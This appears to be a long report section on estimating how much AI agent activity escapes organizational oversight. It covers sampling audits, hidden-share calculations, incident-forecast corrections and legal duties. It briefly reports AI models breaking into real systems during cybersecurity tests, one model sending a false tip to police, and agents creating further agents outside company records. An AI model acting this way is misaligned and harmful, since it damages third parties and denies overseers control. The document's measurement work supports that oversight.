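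GAO looked for omissions through documents and interviews rather than in a random sample, so the seven omissions are a poor basis for estimating how complete the inventory was. Adding them gives 133 uses, which would make the inventory 95% complete, but an IRS procurement official said that the agency had thousands of contracting documents it had not examined for AI.

The IRS could apply its own tax-audit method to those documents. Suppose there are 6,000 contracts, and staff read 300 chosen at random and find 12 that involve AI missing from the inventory. That is 4% of the sample, which implies about 240 of all the contracts, with a 95% interval from roughly 120 to 410. Staff would have to ask the contractors as well as read the documents, since a contract may not mention AI, but they wouldn't need to search employees' laptops.

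## Combining the evidence into one range

An organization can use audits, overlapping lists and planted test agents to estimate how many hidden agents it has. To estimate the share of agent activity that is hidden, it also has to estimate how many actions those agents take and compare that number with the number of actions on record.

### The calculation

The organization starts by choosing a unit and a period, such as tool calls in an average week. The average should cover at least four weeks, because one person can account for most of a single week's activity. Larridin, a software vendor, describes a customer where one engineer spent $5,300 of the $8,200 that all engineers spent on AI coding tools in a week. The next week, that engineer's spending fell by half and another's rose more than sixfold.

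The organization then divides its staff into groups that use agents differently. For each group:

hidden actions = people × share who run hidden agents × weekly actions per person who runs them

Adding up the groups gives *H*, the total number of hidden actions, and:

hidden share = *H* / (*H* + recorded actions)

Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, 500 of them developers. It estimates that 40% of the developers run agents that don't appear in any record, with a range of 25–55%. For the other 4,500 employees, it estimates 5%, with a range of 2–10%.

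| Group | People | Run hidden agents | Weekly actions each | Hidden actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 500 | 200 (40%) | 300 | 60,000 |
| Others | 4,500 | 225 (5%) | 40 | 9,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 425 (8.5%) | | 69,000 |

The company's recorded agents take 231,000 actions a week, so the total is 300,000 and the hidden share is 23%, although only 8.5% of staff are involved. The hidden share is 15% if both percentages are at the bottom of their ranges and 30% if both are at the top.

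If nobody examines 40% of the recorded actions, another 92,400 are unreviewed. The unwatched share is then (69,000 + 92,400) / 300,000, or about 54%.

This calculation covers only agents that employees run. An unlisted server script that makes one tool call a minute takes 10,080 actions a week, more than the non-developers' 225 agents combined. The estimate needs a separate line for such agents.

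### Which input moves the result most

The range of 15–30% assumes that the company knows how many actions each person's agents take, but this may be the least certain input. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time, with actions per person ranging from half to double the central value.

| Input | Range | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|
| Developers who run hidden agents | 25–55% | 17–28% |
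| Weekly actions per such developer | 150–600 | 14–36% |
| Others who run hidden agents | 2–10% | 22–25% |
| Weekly actions per such person | 20–80 | 22–25% |

The company combines the inputs with a simulation that draws each one at random from its range, calculates the hidden share, and repeats this thousands of times. It then reports the range that contains the middle 90% of the results, which in this example is roughly 13% to 37%. Setting every input to its lowest or highest value at once would exaggerate the uncertainty, because independent errors partly cancel out.

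The quickest way to narrow the range is to count actions per developer in the logs of the coding agents that the company already lists, which might take an afternoon. This assumes that developers use hidden agents about as heavily as listed ones. The next step is to audit the computers of 100 randomly chosen developers. If 40 of them have hidden agents, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, and varying this input alone within that margin would move the estimated hidden share only between 19% and 26%. Auditing 100 employees who aren't developers would help much less, because a result of 5% plus or minus 4 points is nearly as uncertain as the original range.

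The unwatched share depends more on how much the company reviews. If between 20% and 60% of recorded actions go unreviewed, the unwatched share is between 38% and 69%. The company can use its own review records to find the unreviewed share, without searching for hidden agents.

### Checking the actions per person

Several studies have counted tool calls per session, meaning one continuous piece of work with an agent. The average was about 38 among data curators at a workshop described in *Agents for Everyone* (2026), and 45.6 among the cloud agents on GitHub in *AgentLogs* (2026). Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports about four prompts in a typical session and about ten actions per prompt, or roughly 40 actions. In *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), open-source developers who shared their logs averaged about 110. At these rates,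 40 actions a week is about one session, and 300 is three to eight.

In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) published logs of their own work with Claude Code and Codex. The 43 developers made 432,510 tool calls in about eight months, or about 290 per developer per week. This is close to the invented figure of 300, but the average probably includes weeks in which some developers used no agent.

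The example's figure of 300 actions a week per developer could be much too low for a company whose developers use agents every day. Anthropic reports that Claude Code runs for 20 hours a week for its average user. The agents that Zhu and colleagues logged made about 155 tool calls per hour of running time, or about 3,100 in 20 hours. That number may overstate typical use, because Anthropic may have counted some hours in which the agent ran only briefly, and a few very heavy users raise its average. If the 200 developers in the example each took 3,000 actions a week, the hidden share would be 73% instead of 23%.

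### A few people may account for most of the activity

Hollick's *The asymmetry of token consumption* reports that the top 10% of users of Cursor, an AI code editor, account for nearly two thirds of all tokens, the units of text that models process. Use was similarly concentrated in the donated chat histories from Prolific. One reason is that heavy users run several agents at once. Among Cursor's most engaged users, 86.6% had started an agent while another was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the top tenth.

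If actions in the example follow Cursor's pattern, 20 of the 200 developers take about 40,000 actions a week, or 2,000 each, while the other 180 average about 110. Without those 20 people, 0.4% of the staff, the hidden share would be 11%.

An audit of 100 randomly chosen developers out of the 500 would include four of the 20 heaviest users on average, but could well include only one or as many as seven. Scaling up from the sample would give a hidden share of 14% with one of these users and 30% with seven. The company should therefore look for the heaviest users separately, for example by checking the computers that exchange the most data with model providers.

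Agents can be very active without getting much work done. According to SemiAnalysis, some Meta employees had agents do research for hours just to climb an internal ranking of token use. Those actions still belong in the count, but they are a poor guide to how much the company depends on agents.

### Dividing staff by occupation

For a real company, "others" is too broad a group, because AI use varies widely by occupation and industry. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45% of surveyed American workers used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026. Across the paper's four combined surveys, the rate was 80% among public relations specialists, 15% among people who stock shelves and fill orders, and 5% among animal caretakers. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that 44% of US employees in technology used AI daily in August 2026, compared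 with 8–17% in seven other industries.

These figures cover all generative AI or all AI, and the evidence on agents is thinner and less consistent. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) reports that the use of agents that can act on other systems is concentrated in computer-based jobs. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), which uses agent configurations shared on GitHub, finds that adoption falls sharply in the highest-paid occupations. But in *Agents on a leash* (2026), Stack Overflow's survey of users of its programming site, 50% of senior executives said they used agents at work every day. Executives who answer such a survey are probably unusual, but the GitHub data may miss people who use agents without sharing their configurations, so a company shouldn't assume that its managers run no agents.

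### Weighing surveys that disagree

A forecaster checking the invented 40% for developers would start with how many developers use agents at all. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% of professional developers used them at work at least weekly in May–July 2026. In Stack Overflow's survey from late April, the figure was 50%.

Each survey's weight should depend on how well it matches the company and in which direction it is likely to be wrong, rather than on its sample size. JetBrains surveyed more than 15,000 developers and Stack Overflow 1,100 people, so an average weighted by sample size would be about 87%. Chance error in a sample of 1,100 is only about 3 points, which can't explain the 40-point gap between the surveys. They must have reached different people or asked different questions, and a larger sample doesn't correct for either.

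Stack Overflow's annual survey offered a separate answer for AI tools that are "not autonomous", so its count of agent users probably excludes people who only use code completion. Our World in Data notes that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. The survey may therefore miss developers who now ask an agent instead of visiting the site, which would make its figure for agent use too low.

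JetBrains limited its figure to professional developers, reweighted the results and surveyed a more recent period, which matters because the share of developers using Claude Code at work had doubled since January. However, JetBrains sells AI coding tools. Its figures for the seven tools it names also add up to only 110% of developers, so if 90% use at least one agent, few can be using more than one unless many use tools JetBrains didn't name. Bick and colleagues found that only 79% of American software developers used any generative AI at work between August 2025 and May 2026.

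A reasonable central estimate for late 2026 is therefore about 70%, with a range of 50–90%.

The forecaster then needs the share of those developers whose agents are hidden. Sonar's *Shadow AI is already writing your code* provides the nearest figure, reporting that 35% of developers use AI tools through personal accounts. Sonar, which sells code-checking software, surveyed more than 1,100 professional developers. Multiplying 70% by 35% gives about 25%, the bottom of the invented range, and a hidden share of 17%.

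Both steps are approximate. Sonar's figure includes chatbots, and an agent on a personal account may still appear in a network log. But a home-made script or an agent on a work account can be hidden if the company keeps no list of them. The invented 40% is plausible for a company with poor records but probably too high for one that licenses coding agents and logs their use.

### When two reports are one piece of evidence

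Agreement between two reports strengthens an estimate only if they reached their figures independently. *Shadow AI, Rogue Agents, and Data Leaks* (Gomez, 2026) reports that Akamai took its 47% figure for AI conversations under personal identities from LayerX, which Akamai recently acquired. A forecaster who finds the figure in both companies' material should count it once.

OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that its agent Codex generated 64% of enterprise customers' output tokens in June 2026, and *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) gives 63.3% for organizational users. Both figures come from OpenAI's own records, so neither independently confirms the other.

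Partial overlap is more common, for example when two vendors have similar customers. If two estimates have the same margin of error *m*, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the margin of their average is:

*m* × √((1 + ρ) / 2)

When two reports each have a margin of error of 10 points, their average has a margin of about 7 points if the errors are independent, 9 if the correlation between them is 0.5, and 10 if both reports use the same data. Nobody can calculate this correlation for most vendor reports, but a forecaster can check whether the reports share a data source, type of customer and definition of unapproved use. If they share all three, it is safest to treat them as one report.

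### From chatbot users to agent users

A forecaster who uses chatbot figures to estimate agent activity needs separate evidence on what fraction of AI users run agents. Johnston and colleagues measured this for OpenAI's products. Among people who used ChatGPT or Codex in the four weeks to June 11, 2026, 17.3% of those on organizational accounts used Codex, compared with fewer than 1% of those on personal accounts. Employees who use personal accounts for work probably fall in between.

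Suppose 30% of the 4,500 non-developers, or 1,350 people, use a personal chatbot account for work. If 1% of them also run an agent, that is 14 people, or 0.3% of all non-developers. If 17.3% do, it is 234 people, or 5.2%. The invented 5% is therefore near the top of what this evidence supports. Counting other companies' agents would raise the estimate, as would growth since June. OpenAI reports that weekly Codex users at its enterprise customers had grown 108-fold in legal jobs and 41-fold in sales since February. Still, this input has little effect on the result, since using 14 people instead of 225 would lower the hidden share only from 23% to 21%.

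The number of agent actions can't be reliably estimated from the number of chat messages. The 17.3% of organizational users who used Codex produced 63.3% of all output tokens with it, so the average Codex user generated about ten times as much text there as the average user did in ChatGPT. Averages can hide this difference. Codex produced 26.8% of the average engineer's tokens but 88.3% of all engineers' tokens combined, because its heaviest users generated far more than the others.

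In the week before June 11, 60.3% of Codex exchanges and 21.9% of ChatGPT exchanges used at least one tool. A count that treats every Codex user as running an agent and every ChatGPT user as chatting will therefore overcount agent use in Codex and undercount it in ChatGPT.

### Whether an economy-wide figure is possible

No economy-wide estimate of the hidden share is defensible at present, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 20–50% of people who use agents at work do so outside company accounts, a range centered on Sonar's 35%. Suppose also that between a quarter and all of those people leave no record that their employer keeps, and that their agents take between half and twice as many actions as other people's. The hidden share could then be from 3% to 67%. Only the first input is supported by any survey, and the calculation omits hidden agents on company accounts and agents that run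 without a user.

Averaging results from many companies wouldn't solve the problem, because activity differs so much between them. OpenAI reports that the top tenth of its enterprise customers generated 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as typical customers in June 2026, up from 2.6 times in January. An economy-wide estimate of the share of actions that escape oversight would depend heavily on how well those companies keep records, and it could be out of date within months.

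Official statistics don't yet show how many people use AI agents. The survey question behind the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) gave machine learning, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples of AI, so the answers don't separate agents from other kinds of AI. A credible national figure would require audits at a random sample of employers, with extra effort to include the heaviest users. Until those audits are done, it is better to publish ranges for particular kinds of companies, such as software firms with more than 1,000 employees.

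### Reporting an estimate

Readers can use an estimate only if they know what it covers. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) is a good model for surveys because it includes a short box with the dates, the number of respondents, how the panel recruited them, the weighting and the confidence level of the intervals. An estimate of hidden activity also needs to state what the method could not detect. The table gives these details for the invented company.

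| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit | Tool calls by AI agents. "Hidden" means that the agent appears in no inventory or record the company ordinarily keeps. |
| Population | All 5,000 employees, including 500 developers |
| Date | Weekly average for November 2–29, 2026 |
| Method | Shares of staff from an anonymous survey; actions per person from the logs of listed agents; recorded actions from logs and bills |
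| Range | Hidden share 23%, with a 90% range of 13–37% from a simulation |
| Largest uncertainty | Weekly actions per developer who runs hidden agents |
| Not seen | Agents inside suppliers' products, agents on servers with no known user, and use that employees did not report |

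## Adjusting risk forecasts for unseen activity

A company that forecasts agent incidents from its own records leaves out the incidents that hidden agents will cause. If it has estimated what share of agent activity is hidden, it can correct the forecast using the risk of a hidden action relative to a recorded one. Nobody appears to have measured that relative risk, so a corrected forecast should be a range.

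### The basic correction

Let *R* be the number of recorded actions in a period, *H* the number of hidden actions, and *p* the probability that a recorded action causes an incident. Let *r* be the relative risk, so that a hidden action causes an incident with probability *rp*. Then:

expected incidents = *pR* + *rpH* = *pR* × (1 + *r* × *H* / *R*)

If *h* is the hidden share, *H* / *R* is the same as *h* / (1 − *h*), which gives:

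expected incidents = incidents from recorded activity × (1 + *r* × *h* / (1 − *h*))

The invented company in the previous section had a hidden share of 23%, so *h* / (1 − *h*) is about 0.30. If hidden actions are as risky as recorded ones, the company should multiply its forecast by 1.3. If they are three times as risky, it should multiply by 1.9, and hidden actions would cause 47% of all incidents.

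The table shows the multiplier for the company's central estimate and for both ends of its 90% range.

| Relative risk *r* | *h* = 13% | *h* = 23% | *h* = 37% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 1.30 | 1.59 |
| 3 | 1.45 | 1.90 | 2.76 |
| 5 | 1.75 | 2.49 | 3.94 |

If *r* is 0.2, the company could leave hidden agents out of its forecast, even if *h* is at the top of its range. If *r* is 5, leaving them out makes the forecast too low by a factor of almost two when *h* is at the bottom of its range.

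### Is a hidden action riskier than a recorded one?

Hidden agents run without the company's safeguards, such as limits on which files they may open and monitors that block bad commands, and their errors can repeat for months before anyone traces them to an agent. *Belief at Risk* (2026), a paper on measuring the risk of AI agents, calculates the risk that remains after controls as a fraction of the agent's intrinsic risk, 0.2 in its example. If hidden agents did the same work with none of those controls, *r* would be 1 / 0.2, or 5.

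However, hidden agents probably don't do the same work as approved ones. A company tends to give its approved agents the important jobs, such as paying suppliers, along with the access those jobs require. According to Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, recent research mostly attributes shadow AI to people looking for quicker ways to work rather than to malice. Many hidden agents only sort files or summarize notes, often while the user watches. Coding agents are an exception, because a hidden one has all the privileges of the developer who started it.

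The answer also depends on the kind of harm. A hidden agent on a personal account may be much more likely than an approved one to leak customer data, but unable to make a wrong payment because it can't reach the payment system. Suppose the company expects 10 leaks and 10 wrong payments a year from its recorded agents, and *r* is 4 for leaks and 0.2 for wrong payments. At a hidden share of 23%, hidden agents add about 12 leaks and fewer than one wrong payment. A single average value of *r* would give the same total but wouldn't show that almost all the extra risk comes from leaks.

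A company could estimate *r* by reviewing random samples of recorded and hidden actions. If reviewers find 3 harmful actions among 300 recorded ones and 6 among 300 taken from the local histories of hidden agents, the estimate of *r* is about 2. With so few harmful actions, though, the 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 12. Reviewers would need to read thousands of actions to narrow it to a useful width.

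Most forecasters will have to ask experts instead. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which concerns attackers who use AI, collects expert estimates for each factor in a risk model and combines them by simulation. The same approach works here. Suppose experts give *r* a 90% range of 0.3 to 5, and the hidden share has a 90% range of 13% to 37%. If the two errors are independent, the multiplier has a central value of about 1.4 and a 90% range of roughly 1.1 to 2.7. This range is wide, but it rules out both ignoring hidden agents and assuming that they cause the large majority of incidents.

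### Unseen activity and unseen incidents

The correction starts from all the incidents that recorded agents cause, but a company knows only about those that someone noticed. A hidden agent can cause an obvious incident, such as emailing the wrong price list to every customer. An incident can also go unnoticed even though the agent's activity was recorded. Anthropic had a record of Claude sending a false tip to the Philadelphia police, but took 72 days to discover it.

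The two gaps need separate corrections:

expected incidents = (noticed incidents from recorded agents / share noticed) × (1 + *r* × *h* / (1 − *h*))

Suppose a company noticed 12 agent incidents last year and traced 3 of them to unrecorded agents. It estimates that it notices 60% of the incidents its recorded agents cause, so it divides the other 9 by 0.6 to get 15 incidents from recorded agents. With *h* at 23% and *r* at 3, the estimated total for all agents is about 28. If the company forgets to remove the 3, it gets about 38, because it counts some of the unrecorded agents' incidents twice.

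The 60% might come from planted test actions or a random sample of logs, and it applies only to recorded agents. The company probably notices a smaller fraction of the incidents that hidden agents cause, which is one reason 3 out of 12 is a poor estimate of the hidden agents' share.

### When better monitoring makes the figures look worse

Suppose agents cause 100 incidents a year at a company, and half of the incidents go undetected, so the company records 50. It then buys a better monitor, and only a quarter go undetected. The next year it records 75, a rise of 50%, although its agents are as safe as before.

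Better detection can also hide a real fall in incidents. If the true number of incidents fell from 100 to 80 while the undetected share fell from 50% to 25%, the recorded count would rise from 50 to 60. True incidents would have to fall by a third for the recorded count to stay level.

According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity test runs after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI's models had got into Hugging Face. As Anthropic widened its search, its count of break-ins during the tests rose from none to three and then to four. A chart of these break-ins by date of discovery would show danger rising from July, although the fourth one found dated from January.

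To tell whether incidents have increased or detection has improved, a company can run the old monitor alongside the new one for a few months. If the old monitor still catches incidents at last year's rate of 50 a year, the rise to 75 comes from better detection. The company should also chart incidents by the date they happened and mark the date of every change in monitoring. Otherwise a manager might conclude that the new monitor has failed, or a forecaster might project the 50% rise into the following year.

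### What a record of zero incidents proves

If a company's agents have completed 10,000 recorded runs without an incident, the risk per run is probably low, but it isn't zero. If each run has an independent probability *p* of causing an incident, the chance of none in 10,000 runs is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.0003. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the risk per run is below about 3 in 10,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.

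The limit is higher if the company would have missed some incidents. If it would notice only 60% of them, the limit is 5 in 10,000. If an incident would have been visible only in the log and nobody examined 8,000 of the runs, the evidence consists of the other 2,000 runs and the limit is 15 in 10,000.

The runs' independence is also doubtful, because runs that share a setup can fail for the same reason. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner. If the 10,000 runs are 100 jobs, each repeated 100 times, and a job either always causes an incident or never does, the company has only 100 independent observations and the limit is about 3 in 100.

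This evidence covers only recorded runs. Hidden agents could cause an incident in one run out of ten, and the recorded total would still be zero. A forecaster who assumes that *r* is at most 3 can put an upper limit of 9 in 10,000 on the incident rate in hidden runs, but that limit may be wrong if the assumption is.

### Counting hidden use twice

Some forecasts already include hidden activity. A forecast based on AI providers' revenue includes what employees pay for personal subscriptions but misses free accounts and models run on laptops. One based on a survey of workers includes hidden use that respondents know about and admit. A forecast based on company inventories leaves out hidden activity.

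If the activity figure already covers all actions, the forecaster should multiply by a smaller factor:

expected incidents = all actions × *p* × (1 + *h* × (*r* − 1))

When *r* is 1, this factor is 1 and no correction is necessary. Suppose provider data show that agents at a company take 300,000 actions a week, and recorded actions cause one incident per 100,000. The uncorrected forecast is 3 incidents a week. If *h* is 23% and *r* is 3, the factor is 1.46 and the corrected forecast is 4.4. A forecaster who used the multiplier for inventories would get 5.7, which is 30% too high.

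It therefore helps to check how a forecaster counted activity before correcting a published forecast. Projections of AI spending and of licensed agents may both be labeled "agent adoption", but only the projection of licensed agents needs the full correction.

### If agents create more agents

A forecast for next year also needs an estimate of next year's hidden share. If recorded actions double in a year while hidden actions triple, the hidden share rises from 23% to 31%. With *r* at 3, total incidents rise about 2.5-fold, although the company's records show only a doubling of activity.

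Hidden activity might grow faster than recorded activity if agents create more agents, as in the growth model by Canale and Soulis that came up earlier in a simpler form. In its full form:

*X* next month = (1 − δ + σφ)*X* + ρ*A*

Here *X* is the number of unapproved tools, *A* is the number of employees who use an unapproved agent, and ρ is the number of tools each of these employees adds per month with an agent's help. As before, δ is the fraction of tools that disappear each month, φ is the fraction that are agents or call a model, and σ is the number of new tools each tool in that fraction creates per month by itself.

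The model uses a separate symbol, ρ, for employees with agents because Canale and Soulis expect them to add tools much faster than employees did when they had to find software made by someone else. A higher ρ raises the number of tools, but that number grows without limit only if σφ is greater than δ, meaning that the tools create new tools faster than old ones disappear.

Suppose a company starts with 1,000 unapproved tools. It has 200 employees who use unapproved agents, each adding one tool every two months, so ρ*A* is 100. A fifth of the tools are agents or call a model, and 5% of tools disappear each month. The forecast then depends on σ:

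| σ (new tools per agentic tool per month) | σφ | After 1 year | After 3 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,460 | 1,840 | levels off at 2,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 2,200 | 4,600 | grows by 100 a month |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 3,390 | 15,400 | grows without limit |

If σ is 0.5, the company can stop the unlimited growth by raising δ from 5% to 15% a month. The first factor in the equation is then 0.95, as it is in the top row, and the number of tools again levels off at 2,000. To raise δ that much, the company would have to find and retire far more tools than it does now. Canale and Soulis wrote their laptop detector partly for this purpose, but they point out that detection alone changes none of the quantities in the model, because someone still has to retire the tools.

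Retiring unapproved tools also may not bring their number back to what it was before agents. In Canale and Soulis's illustration, raising the retirement rate δ from 5% to 15% ends the unlimited growth but leaves 10 unapproved tools per employee, ten times the level for ordinary shadow IT.

All these numbers are invented. Canale and Soulis's main caveat is that they know of no measurement of σ. They cite data showing that tools that change something, rather than only read it, rose from 27% to 65% of MCP tool use in little more than a year, but this shows that agents are acting more, not that they are creating other agents. They don't claim that any organization has passed the threshold. They also note that the model is linear, so it produces exponential growth once σφ exceeds δ, whether or not that would happen in a real company.

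The model can't support a three-year forecast, because the same company could have 1,840 tools or 15,400 by then, depending on a quantity that nobody has measured. The one-year range is much narrower, but forecasters still have to convert the number of tools into actions before using it in the incident formula, because most of the tools in the example aren't agentic and some of the agents may rarely run.

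### What IBM's breach studies say about cost

The most widely cited figures on the harm from shadow AI come from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed people at 600 organizations that had a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. IBM paid for the study and analyzed the results. One in five of these organizations reported a security incident involving shadow AI, and another 11% weren't sure if they'd had one.

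The report contains two cost comparisons that are easy to confuse. The $670,000 in many headlines is the difference in average breach cost between organizations with high levels of shadow AI ($4.74 million) and those with little or none ($4.07 million), whatever caused the breach. Breaches that involved shadow AI cost an average of $4.63 million, only about $200,000 more than the overall average of $4.44 million.

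The 2026 edition covers 602 organizations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, at an average cost of $4.99 million (IBM, 2026). ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control*, a close reading of that edition, says the share reporting a shadow AI incident rose from 20% to 43%, and the average cost of such breaches from $4.63 million to $5.39 million.

The jump from 20% to 43% could reflect more frequent incidents, better recognition of them, or a difference in samples, since ComplexDiscovery notes that each edition uses a new one. The share of organizations reporting regular audits for unapproved AI fell from 34% to 29% in 2026, which is some evidence against better detection. But investigators may have started asking about shadow AI after a breach because they had heard of it, which would raise the figure without any audit. These two points aren't enough to support a forecast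 that the figure will double every year.

Some of the higher cost has nothing to do with shadow AI, because breaches of all kinds became more expensive. It is fairer to compare breaches that had a reported shadow AI incident with other breaches in the same year. If the overall figure is a simple average, breaches without a reported incident cost about $4.39 million in 2025 and $4.69 million in 2026. Breaches with one therefore cost about 5% more in 2025 and 15% more in 2026.

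### Why the cost difference doesn't establish cause

IBM tested each cost factor in isolation, so the $670,000 gap may reflect other differences between the two groups of organizations. Country alone could explain the gap. The average breach cost $10.22 million in the United States, which made up 11% of the sample, and about $3.73 million elsewhere. If American organizations made up 16% of the group with high shadow AI and 5% of the other group, the average costs would be about $4.74 million and $4.07 million even with no effect from shadow AI. Whether the groups differed this much is unknown.

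Weak security could have a similar effect, because an organization that doesn't control its software may have both more shadow AI and worse breaches. Causation could also run the other way, because an expensive breach usually leads to a thorough investigation, which is more likely to turn up unapproved tools. An organization that never found the tool would have answered "no" or "unsure".

The report states that its sampling wasn't scientific, that margins of error can't be applied, and that the effect of omitted variables can't be determined. It also describes its sample as biased toward organizations with more mature security programs. ComplexDiscovery points out that IBM sells the kind of products the findings favor. That affects the choice of headline more than the calculations.

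The report can't be used to estimate *r* because IBM didn't measure AI activity. In 2025, 20% of the organizations had an incident involving shadow AI and 13% had one involving approved AI, a ratio of about 1.5. That ratio would imply an *r* of about 5 if 23% of activity were hidden, but an *r* of about 1 if 61% were. The percentages also count organizations rather than incidents, and the shadow AI figure covers all unapproved AI, including chatbots that appear in a network log. Since every organization in the study had suffered a breach, the data can't be used to determine whether shadow AI makes a breach more likely.

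The studies are more useful as a rough check on severity. To forecast cost instead of the number of incidents, a company would multiply *r* by the cost of a hidden incident relative to a recorded one. If *r* is 1 and that relative cost is 1.15, based on the 2026 figures taken at face value, the multiplier rises only from 1.30 to 1.34. Uncertainty about how often hidden agents cause harm affects the forecast far more.

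### Published forecasts and their assumptions

No published AI risk forecast appears to state a hidden share of agent activity and adjust for it. A few make related assumptions.

Gartner (2025) predicts that more than 40% of enterprises will have a security or compliance incident linked to unauthorized AI by 2030. An annual chance of about 10% per enterprise would be enough to reach that level over five years. The prediction covers unauthorized AI in general and doesn't include a rate per agent or per action. Gartner also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% of organizations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. That figure combines suspicion with evidence, so it doesn't measure hidden use.

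Bello and Hastings come closer to stating the assumption a forecaster needs in *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (2026). In their model of personal AI accounts at work, they assume that only 25% of what existing risk frameworks cover is enforceable when the employee owns the account. This leaves a gap of 77% at a company with no technical controls, which shrinks to 8% as the company adds all seven types of control in the model, such as software that blocks uploads of confidential files. When they varied the 25% between 15% and 40%, the gap without controls ranged from 63% to 86%.

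Bello and Hastings conclude that banning personal AI leaves risk close to where it started, and Canale and Soulis cite this as a reason to think that prohibition alone doesn't work. That may well be true, but the model behind the conclusion can't show it. Bello and Hastings define prohibition as a policy with no technical controls, and only technical controls reduce risk in their equations, so a ban has no effect by assumption. They describe the model as directional rather than empirical.

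*Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes) describes an industry report estimating that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may sit in policies that were never designed for them. The company behind the report, AIUC, sells insurance for AI agents. The 90% figure concerns risks that insurers haven't priced. An organization can log everything an agent does even if its insurer hasn't priced the risk, so the figure doesn't measure how much agent activity escapes oversight. The report also describes a scenario in which a severe event causes $100 billion in direct losses, but gives no probability for it.

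An insurer could still use the correction. If it sets a premium from a client's own list of agents, it should allow for the agents that aren't on the list. If it sets the premium from past claims, hidden agents will have caused some of those claims, so applying the full multiplier would mean charging the client twice for the same agents.

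## Laws and company policies when some activity is unseen

To meet many legal duties, a company needs a list of its AI systems. It has to assign someone to oversee each system, keep its logs and report its failures, which it can't do for an agent it doesn't know about. In most cases the duty still applies, so the company breaks the rule without knowing it.

### The EU AI Act's duties on organizations that use AI

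The AI Act puts most of its duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organizations that use such systems to assign competent people to oversee each system, to monitor how it works, and to keep its automatic logs for at least six months. They must also inform the people affected and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities.

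Suppose a recruiter pays for an agent on a personal account and has it rank applicants. Nobody else at the company oversees it, and the applicants don't know about it. It is less clear whether the company has breached its duty to keep logs, because the EU AI Act's duty covers only logs under the company's control. The company may therefore break no rule on logs and still have no records to show a rejected applicant. It could even argue that it isn't the deployer, since the Act defines a deployer as whoever uses a system "under its authority". A company that knew about such use and ignored it would have trouble making that argument.

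These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU moved the start date for most high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. The European Commission lists August 2, 2028, as the start date for high-risk AI inside regulated products. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the rules will cover systems already on the market by the 2027 date only if someone substantially modifies them afterward. An agent product on sale today could therefore stay outside the rules for years.

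Most office agents, such as one that reconciles invoices, aren't high-risk, but a training duty still covers them. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) reduced this to taking measures that support such understanding. A general course would probably be enough, even if the company didn't know which agents its staff used.

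Listing an agent doesn't by itself satisfy the rules on logs. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that most midsize companies have policies on keeping logs but often can't prove these policies cover the AI systems in question.

### Data protection, inventories and infrastructure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, covers any agent that handles personal data. A company has to record how it uses personal data, give people a copy of their data on request, and report serious leaks to the regulator. If an unlisted agent copies customer files to an outside service, the record is wrong and the copies that customers receive may be incomplete. The deadline for reporting a leak starts only when the company becomes aware of it, so a company that doesn't look for leaks has fewer to report. The European Commission proposed looser reporting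 rules in November 2025, but the deadline would still start when the company becomes aware of the leak.

In the United States, the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls for a mechanism to inventory AI systems. The framework is voluntary, and a company could have such a mechanism without having a complete list. It could therefore follow this part of the framework even if half of its AI agent activity were hidden.

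Federal agencies have a stricter duty. A 2025 White House memorandum requires most of them to inventory their AI uses every year and to apply safeguards such as testing and human oversight to high-impact uses. If nobody reports a use, nobody can classify it as high-impact, so it may go without those safeguards. The IRS contractor that used AI to verify identities without the agency's knowledge shows how easily this could happen.

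Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act requires operators in 11 sectors to register assets, run a risk management program and report cyber incidents. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues argue that this law and similar ones, such as the EU's NIS2 directive, assume operators can identify their systems, observe them and reconstruct what happened after an incident. An unlisted agent would be missing from the risk program, and after an outage the operator might not know which commands the agent had sent. The researchers warn that operators may appear compliant but lack the evidence to show oversight.

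California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that develop the most advanced models. It requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from their own internal use of these models (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*). The assessment will miss any agents that a researcher starts outside the systems the developer monitors. A legal commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), says an Illinois law goes further by making the development of a model a trigger for regulation. The commentary also describes annual outside audits as an indirect check on what happens inside developers. An outside auditor could test whether the developer's list of agents is complete, which a self-assessment can't do convincingly.

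### Does the AI Act cover agents in internal tests?

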